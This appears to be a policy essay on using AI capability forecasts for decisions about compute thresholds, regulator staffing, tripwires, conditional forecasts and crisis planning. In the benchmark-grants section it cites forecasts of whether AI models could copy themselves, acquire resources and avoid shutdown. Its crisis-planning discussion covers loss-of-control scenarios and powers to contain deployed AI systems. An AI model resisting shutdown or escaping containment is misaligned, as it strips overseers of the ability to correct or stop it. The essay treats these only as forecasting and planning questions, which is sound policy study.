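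A jump of that size would also eliminate the warning in the earlier example, because a model seven months ahead of trend uses up nearly all of the 7.2-month buffer before the next test. To keep 3.7 months of warning through such a jump, the developer would need to lower the alert level by about another two doublings, to roughly a sixteenth of the dangerous ability. This would cause more false alarms, each of which takes staff away from other work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often such jumps happen, and one model is poor evidence of that.

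A developer may be able to forecast its next model better than an outsider extrapolating a trend. Capability rises in steps as new models arrive, and the size of the next step depends partly on the computing power and training methods the developer plans to use. The developer can therefore ask for a *conditional forecast*, a prediction that assumes a given choice, such as how well a model would exploit flaws if trained according to a particular plan. If the forecast range includes the dangerous level, the developer can secure its systems before training or train a smaller model.

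The trend in one skill can also be a poor guide to harm. To break into a well-maintained system, an attacker has to find a flaw that nobody has fixed, so a jump in the ability to exploit flaws adds less danger there if finding them is still hard. But many organizations are slow to fix flaws that are already public, and a model that can exploit flaws but not find them could seriously damage those organizations. A developer deciding how long to restrict such a model would want to know how quickly its potential victims will install fixes, which a forecast of AI progress leaves out.

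## Which capability forecasts bear on a regulator's rules, staff and triggers

A regulator usually learns about a new model later than its developer does, and takes longer to prepare its measures, because it may have to amend a law or recruit specialists on government pay. It also has to write one set of rules that covers every company. Some forecasts that a developer can ignore, such as how many companies will be training large models in three years, therefore matter a great deal to a regulator.

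### Where to set a compute threshold

A *compute threshold* applies a rule to any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation. It is convenient because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

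In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary *code of practice* that explains one way to meet these duties. In a statement printed with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they had assumed the duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies, because the Act's definition concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But they warned that a threshold that covered a handful of models when the Act passed might cover hundreds within a few years.

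Kumar and Manning forecast that number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a 3.4-fold estimate from a detailed analysis of chip supply and the 6.3-fold growth in training from 2017 to 2023. They also assumed that 40% of this computing power would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided the training share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the computing power spent on training.

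| Models the rule would cover | Count in April 2025 | Median count by the end of 2028 (90% range) | New models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 (103–306) | about 37 (20–75) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 (45–148) | about 21 (12–40) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | | | 14–16 (6–35) |

In the first two rows, the last column spreads the increase since April 2025 evenly over the period. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models to rise each year, so the later years would have more new models than the average.

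The forecast is only a rough guide to how many models the Act covers. It counts models released only in China, which the EU wouldn't regulate, and may count image and video generators that fall outside the Act. But it leaves out versions of existing models that other companies have modified, and it misses many models far smaller than the leading ones because its database records only notable models. The forecast also depends heavily on the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest model, which reflects how many companies can afford to train at that scale.

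Whether this matters depends on what the regulator would do with the answer. Suppose it is choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The choice affects only the models in between, and the median figures imply about 56 new ones by the end of 2028. If examining each model costs $1 million, including the company's own work, covering them all would cost $56 million. Suppose also that, as for the evaluation unit, a dangerous capability would cause $500 million of damage and examination would prevent 80% of it, or $400 million. Covering these models is then worthwhile if the chance that at least one of them has the capability is above 56/400, or 14%.

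At the low end of both ranges, there would be only about 30 such models and the switch point would be about 8%. At the high end, there would be about 130 models and the switch point would be about 33%. Anywhere within these ranges, a regulator who thinks the chance is 5% should raise the threshold, and one who thinks it is 50% should keep it. A better count would help only a regulator who puts the chance between 8% and 33%.

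The more important forecast is how dangerous a model well behind the largest can be. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, argue that a fixed threshold goes out of date because models trained with little computation keep getting better. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. Even if the governor had not vetoed the bill, it would not have covered that model.

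A threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models or miss a dangerous one. Raising the threshold reduces the workload but makes misses more likely. The regulator could reduce both problems by considering ability tests as well as computation, which the chairs recommended exploring. They also wanted a quick way for a company to show that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced.

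A threshold that moves with the largest training run, like the one in the last row of the table, would keep the annual count fairly steady without anyone forecasting the growth of computing power. This fits a law aimed at the most advanced models. But a company couldn't know in advance whether the rule covered its model, because that would depend on what its rivals trained. A model could also fall outside the rule because a rival had trained a bigger one, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before.

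How far ahead the regulator must forecast depends on how quickly it can change the rule. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by a *delegated act*, without passing a new law. If that takes a year, the Commission needs to forecast how many models will arrive next year and can forecast 2028 later.

The EU has been slow to update its threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an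 update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July didn't suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). A regulator with this record should plan on a lead time of well over a year.

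### How many staff to hire

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has to hire people before the models arrive. The chairs endorsed a proposal for 100 staff in its safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act.

If all 100 staff did nothing but examine new models, they could spend 1.3 person-years on each at the top of Kumar and Manning's range, about 75 new models a year. They could spend 2.7 at the median and about five at the bottom. The forecast of model numbers therefore affects the decision only if an examination takes between 1.3 and five person-years. If it takes less, 100 staff are enough across the whole range, and if it takes more, they are too few even at the bottom. The AI Office can find out how long an examination takes by timing its first few.

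Some of the work depends on the number of companies rather than the number of models. Each company writes one document describing how it manages risk, which may cover all its models, so doubling its releases doesn't double that part of the work. If the same ten companies produce most of the 165 models, the office will need far fewer people for this task than if every model had its own document.

The chairs also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following AI developments and working out what they meant for its work, because staff were always meeting urgent deadlines. They proposed a foresight unit of people with strong technical records. Such a unit would be most useful if it estimated answers to questions like the ones above, such as how long examinations take, how much the smaller models can do, and how soon the threshold will need to change.

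### What to ask of companies

Companies that sign the code also commit to making forecasts. Under Measure 1.1, a company defines severity tiers for a systemic risk, then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

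A regulator learns more from asking when a particular company's models will pose a specific danger than from asking when AGI will arrive. The form of the answer also matters. If the AI Office needs 12 months to recruit biologists and reviews its staffing once a year, its decision window runs from month 12 to month 24. An answer of "between 2027 and 2030" gives the office almost no information about that window. A probability for each half-year would give it what it needs, but the code allows companies to answer either way.

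Companies' answers are also hard to combine. Each company defines its own tiers and estimates when it will pass the next one, so two companies may be forecasting different events. Measure 1.1 lets companies draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other companies, which would encourage them to agree on a common event. A pooled forecast could also reduce the influence of a single company that gives late dates to avoid attention or early dates to impress investors.

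But a pooled forecast can understate the chance that at least one company reaches a tier. Suppose five companies each put their own chance of reaching a certain tier in the AI Office's window at 20%. The average is 20%, but as with the developer's three thresholds, the chance that at least one company reaches the tier is probably higher, and would be 67% if the companies' chances were independent. An office that would hire biologists at anything above 30% might wait if it looked only at the average, so it should ask for the chance that at least one company reaches the tier.

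Pooling also doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as the biorisk experts' belief that AI was years away from matching virologists.

The companies that signed the code meet with the AI Office in a taskforce to discuss it, and on 27 March 2026 the taskforce discussed pooled forecasts. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes the 17 July meeting and does not mention pooled forecasts. At that meeting, the AI Office explained how records of people's use of released models can help companies assess risk. Such records could also help check earlier forecasts of misuse.

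The July meeting also discussed clauses that let a company go further with risky capabilities if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If several companies have them, one company's progress can loosen the limits on the others, so the regulator needs to forecast the progress of the least careful company as well as the most advanced one. For now, companies can also forecast on their own, and METR's template for their safety documents includes a section for this, with headings for current forecasts and future work.

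### When to act

Sarma and colleagues also find that waiting to see what happens to workers makes sense only on a long timeline. Their review then matches each policy area to a signal that should prompt action. The last column of the table below adds the forecast that a government would still need.

| Area | Signal for action | Forecast still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before release | How soon the danger follows the first sign of it |
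| Jobs | Job losses, wage changes and shifts in productivity | Whether job losses will outrun the programs meant to help |
| Research, training and infrastructure | None, because support should be continuous | How long each project takes to pay off |

Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, and that governments should also look at whether the ability changes anything in practice, such as the balance between attackers and defenders. They accept that their advice on jobs fails if AI quickly automates a large part of office work, because retraining is little use without comparable jobs to train for. A labor ministry that needs three years to set up a new benefit therefore has to forecast whether job losses could go from visible to severe in less time than that.

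Sarma and colleagues say governments should stop assuming a long timeline if, for example, AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating such signals as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically. They think it is hard to specify a threshold in advance, that people will dispute its significance when AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

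Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, make part of the case for tripwires. With an "if-then" commitment, a government or company decides in advance who will act and how once a model shows a stated ability, so nobody has to predict when it will. They want governments to make such commitments and to be able to verify and enforce those of developers. But they share one of Sarma and colleagues' worries: developers' published thresholds differ, outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one, and a dispute over whether it has can stop everyone from acting. Such doubts can last a long time. Anthropic's models, for example, may have crossed its threshold for automated research months before the company declared it met.

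Whether a tripwire should be automatic depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a delay. The agency that starts its evaluation unit in stages uses the easier test as a tripwire. If models pass, it spends another $32 million, and there is an even chance that the capability arrives in the window, so false alarms waste $16 million on average. If a committee took six months to confirm the decision, the unit would open six months late. There would be a 25% chance of the capability arriving in those months, so the delay would allow an average of $100 million in damage that the unit would otherwise have prevented. The agency should therefore agree in advance to spend the money. If the response were instead a ban on new releases that cost the economy $2 billion, half the alarms would waste that amount, and a six-month review would cost far less.

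A tripwire also has to be set early enough to leave time to respond. If the length of software task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 32-fold during the 18 months needed to build the unit. An agency that considered models dangerous once they could complete three-week projects, about 120 working hours, would have to start building when they could manage tasks of under four hours. Few officials would see any danger then, which is probably why agencies tend to start late. An automatic rule would help, but only if someone had forecast the growth rate when writing it.

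### Whether a policy would change the outcome

A government that knows when to act also needs to know whether its action would help. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts often leave this out. An official told that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't learn whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend asking *conditional* questions, such as how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

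The forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, tried something similar in a workshop for the AI Pathways project. Specialists listed and ranked indicators that would show which of several scenarios was unfolding. They then identified US government policies and joint actions by leading AI companies that were relevant to the twenty or so most important indicators, and wrote forecasting questions about them. About 20 people took part, in teams that combined technical and policy experts with at least one professional forecaster. Only five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are medians. The median of five answers is one person's answer, so these figures are better for finding questions worth a larger study than for making a decision.

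Conditional forecasts also have a deeper problem. Suppose lawmakers considering a licensing law ask forecasters for the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack if the law passes and if it doesn't. The forecasters think AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that lawmakers will probably pass the law only if progress is fast.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
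| Chance of an attack with the law | 36% | 4% |
| Chance of an attack without it | 45% | 5% |

In this example the law reduces the chance of an attack by a fifth, whether AI progress is fast or slow. But if the law passes, progress is probably fast, so the correct conditional forecast is 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 4%, or about 30%. If it doesn't pass, progress is probably slow, and the forecast is 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5%, or 13%. A lawmaker who took the difference between those forecasts as the law's effect would conclude that the law more than doubled the danger. Holding the chance of fast progress at one half in both cases gives the right comparison, which is 20% with the law and 25% without it.

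Statisticians call it *confounding* when something that makes the policy more likely also makes the bad outcome more likely. Forecasters can avoid most of the problem by answering separately for fast and slow progress, or by imagining that the law passes for an unrelated reason, such as a bargain over another bill. The second method is simpler to explain but requires people to ignore information they would normally use.

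The forecasts are also hard to check because the law either passes or it doesn't, so only one of the two conditional forecasts can be compared with what happened. Even a forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary questions therefore has no direct record of estimating a policy's effect. For a policy that many similar companies could adopt, such as a filter, a government might learn more by comparing those that adopt it with those that don't, or by running a trial.

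### Planning with fewer forecasts

Winter and Bullock want governments to depend on forecasts as little as possible. They propose *radical optionality*, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Governments would protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies secure them, hire more experts than they currently need, and require companies to report on their models. The burden on companies would be small. A reporting rule proposed under the Biden administration, for example, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Where rules are needed, Winter and Bullock prefer ones that take effect only after a stated event, and definitions that an agency can update without a new law.

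The strategy rests on four stated assumptions: there is a real possibility within ten years of AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did; its abilities and risks are very uncertain; governments will have to oversee it; and building the capacity to do so takes years. Winter and Bullock admit that some of this is prediction, and that the preparations would be mostly redundant if AI progress stopped and insufficient if the danger were already close.

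It is easy to agree that this is possible within ten years, and Kumar and Manning's range or a dispute between 2030 and 2035 hardly affects that forecast. But the strategy also depends on a forecast of warning time, because a government that waits for clear evidence before regulating needs enough time between the evidence and the harm to use its new capacity. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills in 2023, which suggests that an agency with excellent staff might still lack the legal power to act. Their conditional rules are therefore more important than the rest of the list, because lawmakers can pass them before the evidence arrives.

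Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on these preparations. Even if there were a 95% chance that a measure was useless, they say, the remaining 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over. This reasoning would justify almost any precaution, as the switch-point formula does when the loss is enormous. The preparations also need experts, whom governments find hard to recruit, as Winter and Bullock themselves describe. An agency that can hire only 100 people has to divide them between cybersecurity, biology and other dangers, so it needs to know which danger is likely to come first.

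Mengesha and colleagues start from the crises themselves, borrowing *capability-based planning* from defense and homeland security. In this approach, "capability" means something a government can do, such as shutting down a data center. They argue against ranking risks by likelihood, using Britain as an example. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. An official would need an AI forecast before applying either limit.

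In the first of the method's three steps, the team builds a library of scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting only familiar scenarios, it divides each group by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. A narrow set of scenarios can skew the results, as in an American planning exercise where 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism and the resulting list of capabilities was weighted towards it too.

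The team then rates each government capability in each scenario. It asks whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it, then scores how well it would work and what harm it might do to others. Finally, the government picks a rule for choosing capabilities, such as favoring those that help in the most scenarios without backfiring or those that matter most in the worst scenarios.

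In a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, most of the 13 could not have been used in time without preparation. Most of the rules produced similar rankings, with mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this holds up, a government could start on those two before its officials agree on how likely each crisis is. The evidence so far is slight, because Mengesha and colleagues made the ratings themselves and used at most two for each judgment. They say they consider the rankings tentative.

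The method still contains forecasts, though they are less visible. It counts every scenario equally, which is itself a rough judgment about what to prepare for. When several scenarios fitted, the team preferred the more severe one. Whether a government could use a capability in time depends on how fast the crisis develops. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that most of their scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress. A planner who expects slow progress could give more weight to the scenarios that fit it and see whether the ranking changes. If it stays the same, the planner need not settle how fast AI will progress.

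The pilot's ranking changed when the team counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright. Containing AI systems already in use came first, and mobilizing institutions fell almost to the bottom. Powers to contain AI models, computers and infrastructure were also the only ones needed in the worst scenarios but not in the less extreme ones. Getting such powers wrong can do serious harm. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. A legislature deciding whether to grant containment powers therefore needs to know the chance of a crisis that only containment could stop and the chance that a future government would abuse the powers. Neither approach provides these forecasts.

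## Whether forecasts have changed decisions in practice

Decision-makers can ignore a forecast even when it is relevant and arrives in time. In spring 2026, a forecaster who had ranked first on Manifold for about a year argued that this usually happens. The forecaster wrote that enthusiasts start with a tool and look for a use, as blockchain promoters did, when they should start with a problem. By the forecaster's estimate, donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money where it does the most good, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The movement could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 people saved from malaria, but not to a decision that a forecast had clearly improved.

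Some supporters of forecasting concede much of this. In *Manifund Essay Prize*, the organizers of Manifest, a forecasting festival, invited essays on how to use forecasts to make better decisions, because the forecasting movement didn't seem to be achieving this.

### Accurate forecasts that nobody used

Inaccuracy doesn't seem to be the main reason forecasts go unused. Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* describes a four-year forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community launched in 2011. The winning team reported that its best forecasts were about 34% better than those of a prediction market whose traders were intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The intelligence agencies still didn't adopt the team's methods.

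Cost can't be the whole explanation either. Norway's defense research establishment ran a three-year tournament with 1,375 participants for less than half of one researcher's annual work. Paal suspects that people are put off by the time it takes to learn and apply the methods, and that the questions are often too narrow. Questions in the American tournament typically resolved within about 100 days, whereas many important decisions depend on broader, vaguer questions.

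The founder of two companies that have run forecasting systems for more than 150 businesses, agencies and think tanks blames office politics when forecasts go unused. The founder said no client had ever canceled because the forecasts were inaccurate. Clients canceled because too few employees took part or senior people didn't use the results. Leaders ignored accurate forecasts of product demand and budget overruns when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder has a motive to blame customers, but also has little to gain from announcing that they don't use the product.

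A former HM Treasury official who now runs a forecasting organization described the same problem from inside government. If officials put a bare percentage in advice to a minister, the minister's office will probably send it back as too technical. Senior officials often don't know which risks to watch, while forecasters compete to be two percentage points more accurate on questions that no official asked. The former official finds forecasting most useful when two people discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. A gap like that matters to the decision only if the switch point lies between the two estimates. The agency's first two forecasters, at 25% and 60%, would both have started the unit.

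The official would also count it as a success if a minister received the same advice with better reasoning behind it. Better reasoning may help with the next decision, but the forecast had no value for this one.

### What can be checked in public

In a long reply to the critical essay, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive agreed with many of its concerns, but said that the institute's work had informed decisions about AI companies' safety policies and that the institute had advised senior American national security officials. The chief executive couldn't publish most of the details, which the institute had shared mainly with its funders, so outsiders can't tell which policy changed or how. Prominent reports cite the institute's research, but citations don't establish that it changed a decision.

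One reader objected that the forecasts might have done harm if companies relied on them, because superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI too low. The chief executive acknowledged that superforecasters and typical experts often underestimate AI progress, though this doesn't settle whether they underestimate extinction risk.

The reply did include one case with a public record. In late 2022 the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and forecasters who disagreed sharply about AI. The most concerned third had a median estimate of 7.5% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the least concerned third had 0.01%. Both groups expected AI to score about 87% on a mathematics benchmark and 89% on a general knowledge benchmark by 2030, so scores rising as predicted could leave their disagreement about the danger unchanged.

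The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, then offered grants of $0.3 million to $3 million for benchmarks that would test AI agents on difficult real-world tasks. In its call for proposals, it cited the tournament as evidence that debate over existing measures produced little agreement. It also cited a follow-up project that had found it more useful to ask whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group put the chance at 28.3% and the skeptics put it at 1%, but the skeptics said such a finding would make them more worried.

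This decision can be traced partly to a specific forecast. The call for proposals also lists other reasons, including researchers' complaints about existing benchmarks, and the chief executive says only that the tournament partly inspired it. The forecasts were inaccurate, since GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the general knowledge test in 2023, close to what both groups had expected for 2030. The forecasts still helped because the grantmaker cared that the two groups agreed about the scores.

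Other cases are hard to find. The blog post *Powerful Predictions* looked for them among organizations that both make forecasts and try to influence AI policy. It found government documents in Britain, the European Union and the Netherlands that cite Epoch AI's research, and this research may have informed the EU's compute threshold. It found no documented use of a long list of AI forecasting questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned. The search was quick and relied partly on an AI model, so it could easily have missed some cases.

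Two organizations have publicly changed direction because of what they expected from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long concentrated on technical alignment research. MIRI (2024) announced that it thought this research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, its new top priority was public communication and policy change, partly because it had grown more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. That hope is a political forecast, and without it a shorter timeline might have led MIRI only to speed up its research. MIRI gave no probabilities in either announcement, so outsiders can't work out what would have led it to choose differently.

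The other is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well, and described AGI by 2030 as plausible. In January 2026 it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it now thought arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030. The current version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives this later forecast but keeps the same strategy. That may be consistent, because if the strategy makes sense for any arrival before about 2035, the switch point lies beyond both forecasts. But an organization attached to its new strategy would have behaved the same way, and 80,000 Hours hasn't published a switch point that would distinguish these explanations.

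The clearest cases in AI companies are Anthropic's decisions to postpone its study of isolated networks and to declare that its threshold for automated research had been met. Anthropic, like MIRI and 80,000 Hours, acted on its own judgment about the future. Of these decisions, only the benchmark grants rested on an outside group's published forecasts, and the grantmaker was already a customer for that group's research. This fits the founder's account, since leaders who act on their own forecasts don't give up any authority.

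Forecasting would not need to change many decisions to repay $100 million. The institute's chief executive notes that governments and donors are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, and a 1% improvement in how they spend $10 billion would cover the cost. But nobody has published an estimate of the improvement, and the few documented cases are not enough to produce one.

### Whose choices METR's time horizon informs

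METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measurement of AI progress, so it is a good place to look for changed decisions. It has changed forecasts, and the AI Futures Project uses it in its models. AI safety researchers also use it to judge which experiments to plan for the coming months.

Investors use METR's graph too. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was this one. Sequoia extrapolated the curve to predict that AI agents would reliably do a day's expert work by 2028 and a year's by 2034. A critic who had contributed a task to METR's tests argued that the graph therefore helps AI companies and their backers more than the public, and may do more harm than good. But nobody has shown that a particular investment depended on the graph, and investors had many other reasons to put money into AI.

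The measure becomes useful to a regulator or developer once someone has worked out what length of task would call for action. METR did something like this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It extrapolated the trend aggressively and concluded that, if the trend held, another six months of development would pose little risk of the kinds it was studying. A developer could act on such a forecast. A longer projected horizon would have been a reason to add safeguards or slow down, though there is no public sign that OpenAI would have done either.

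### One narrow bet or a robust plan

*Powerless Predictions* (Leicht, 2025) argues that AI policy groups pay little attention to the specifics of predictions made by people close to them, and that hardly anyone works out what detailed forecasts imply for lobbying. Leicht blames this for several failures of the AI safety campaigns of 2023 and 2024. Advocates didn't foresee that the economic value of AI would turn governments against international safety summits, or that close ties to one party would put President Biden's executive order on AI at risk. They also didn't allow for compute thresholds becoming less precise, which Leicht thinks contributed to the veto of California's bill. Better capability forecasts might have helped with the thresholds, but the first two mistakes were about politics. Leicht is also judging with hindsight, which makes all three mistakes look easier to foresee than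 they were.

Leicht proposes that each organization choose one narrow prediction and build its alliances, hiring and proposals around it. AI policy moves mostly in short periods after events such as a major misuse of AI or a wave of layoffs, when lawmakers listen to groups that already have a record on the issue. Under this approach, an organization that expects job losses to come first would work with unions now, though it may become nearly irrelevant if something else comes first. Leicht accepts that risk and expects the organizations together to cover the possibilities that each one neglects.

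An invented example shows when this works. Suppose three kinds of crisis are equally likely to come first. An organization that specializes in one kind has a 40% chance of getting its law passed if that crisis comes first, and no chance otherwise. An organization that covers all three has a 10% chance whichever comes first. The specialist succeeds about 13% of the time, slightly more often than the generalist. The table shows the chance that at least one of nine organizations succeeds, if their successes are independent apart from the effect of which crisis comes first.

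| What the nine organizations do | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All cover all three crises | 61% |
| Three specialize in each crisis | 78% |
| All specialize in the same crisis | 33% |

Specializing helps only if organizations choose different crises. Leicht warns against correlated decisions for this reason, but counts on funders and private initiative to diversify the bets. That may be optimistic, since Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. A funder can reduce this risk by funding bets that others have neglected. 80,000 Hours called its change "taking a bet", and the bet was safer because other groups offer career advice on other causes. It said that those causes would get less attention and invited people to start new projects for them.

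Unlike one advocacy group among many, a sole regulator has nobody else to cover the dangers it ignores. Suppose its 100 staff could prevent 80% of the harm from one danger by all working on it, or 50% of the harm from whichever of three dangers came by dividing their time. The regulator should put everyone on one danger only if the chance that it comes first is above 50/80, or 62.5%. For the advocacy group in the previous example, the threshold for specializing in one crisis was 10/40, or 25%. The regulator's threshold is higher because the first few specialists in each area probably prevent most of the harm, whereas an advocacy group with only modest credentials on an issue may be ignored. A regulator is therefore usually better off dividing its staff, while one advocacy group among many is better off betting on a single crisis.

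### When a forecast changes what it predicts

*Reflexivity* is the effect of a forecast on the thing it forecasts. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry used the law as the baseline for its technology plans, which helped firms and governments coordinate their investment. AI forecasts could work similarly. Predictions of fast progress attract money and talent that speed it up, while pessimistic ones may slow it down.

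The critic of the time horizon graph thinks it has already become a target of this kind. But publication can't explain most of the trend, because METR first published the graph in March 2025 and the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since publication, but companies have also spent far more on computers and used AI in their own research, and no one has separated these causes.

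A forecast can also defeat itself, which is harder for a planner to handle. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 25% chance of arriving in the agency's window if the agency waits, but only an 8% chance if it starts the unit, because developers who know that testers are coming take more care. A published forecast of 25% will prompt the agency to start, which lowers the chance to 8%. A forecast of 8% is below the switch point of 10%, so the agency will wait and the chance will be 25%, which means no single forecast stays correct once the agency acts on it.

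The forecaster can solve this by publishing both figures, each with the choice it assumes. The agency then compares an average cost of $48 million for starting the unit ($40 million plus 8% of $100 million) with $125 million for waiting (25% of $500 million), and starts it. If the agency looked only at the 8%, it would cancel the unit and lose the caution that had made the danger unlikely. The agency should also expect criticism if it starts the unit and nothing happens, because this will look like a false alarm. A record of both forecasts would help it respond.

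*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes building such assumptions into law. AI models with access to each company's code and research notes would estimate the probability of specific disasters if the company continued as planned. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause. The pause would end when the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a set period. Because the forecasts always assume that work continues, the pause itself would not make the danger appear to be over.

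Abaluck wants the rule to make developers more cautious, but expects that some might hide information instead, and proposes audits and penalties for concealment. The proposal also depends on AI models forecasting rare disasters, which nobody has yet shown they can do. His analysis finds that the best models are about as accurate as the median public participant in a forecasting test, and less accurate than superforecasters. He would add superforecasters' predictions until the models catch up, and leaves open what probability should trigger a pause. He acknowledges that regulators would ideally know how much each possible rule would reduce the risk, which these forecasts don't show.

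### Writing down the choice beforehand

The simplest way to tie a forecast to a choice is for the decision-maker to write down, before seeing the forecast, what they will do for each possible result. For the laboratory trial, the agency would write "start" beside a pass and "wait" beside a failure. For the benchmark study, it would write "start" beside both results, so it could cancel the study. The note should also name who will act and by what date, because otherwise the leaders can reopen the question if they dislike the answer.

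A reader, untanglerfish, similarly asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The reader left the figures blank, and choosing them is the hard part. 80,000 Hours has said that it plans to identify signs that its strategy is going wrong, but gives only general examples, such as new information about the likely course of AI. To choose the figures, it would have to decide how much later AGI could arrive before its old strategy became the better one.

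Anthropic's policy allowed it to declare its threshold for automated research met based on a forecast, and it did so. But it had already replaced its original promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. A commitment binds an organization more firmly if someone else can enforce it, which is an argument for putting important commitments in law or in a contract.

Some funders use forecasts more loosely. *Powerful Predictions* reports that Open Philanthropy's staff regularly predict the results of grants and later check their predictions. GiveWell, which recommends and funds charities, had forecasters on Metaculus make predictions related to its grants and explain their reasoning. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* reports that GiveWell split a $3,500 prize pool among five contributors and could compare their arguments with its own. This approach costs very little and ties each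 question to a funder with a decision to make. There is no public evidence yet that either practice has changed a grant decision.

The founder with 150 clients now presents forecasts as part of a few scenarios, with the decisions each would require, instead of on their own. The founder says that leaders already think this way and that ignoring a forecast is more noticeable when it is part of the plan they are discussing, but doesn't claim that using scenarios fully solves the problem.

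There is little evidence that any of these practices improves decisions. The tournaments measured accuracy, and a researcher who helps run a platform for predicting the results of social science studies knew of no randomized trial on decisions, though she was working on one. An organization can collect some evidence itself by having officials record their choice before and after they read a forecast. If it did this for 20 decisions and the forecasts changed three, with an expected gain of $5 million each, it would estimate that the forecasts were worth about $15 million. It could compare that with what it paid for the forecasts for all 20 decisions.
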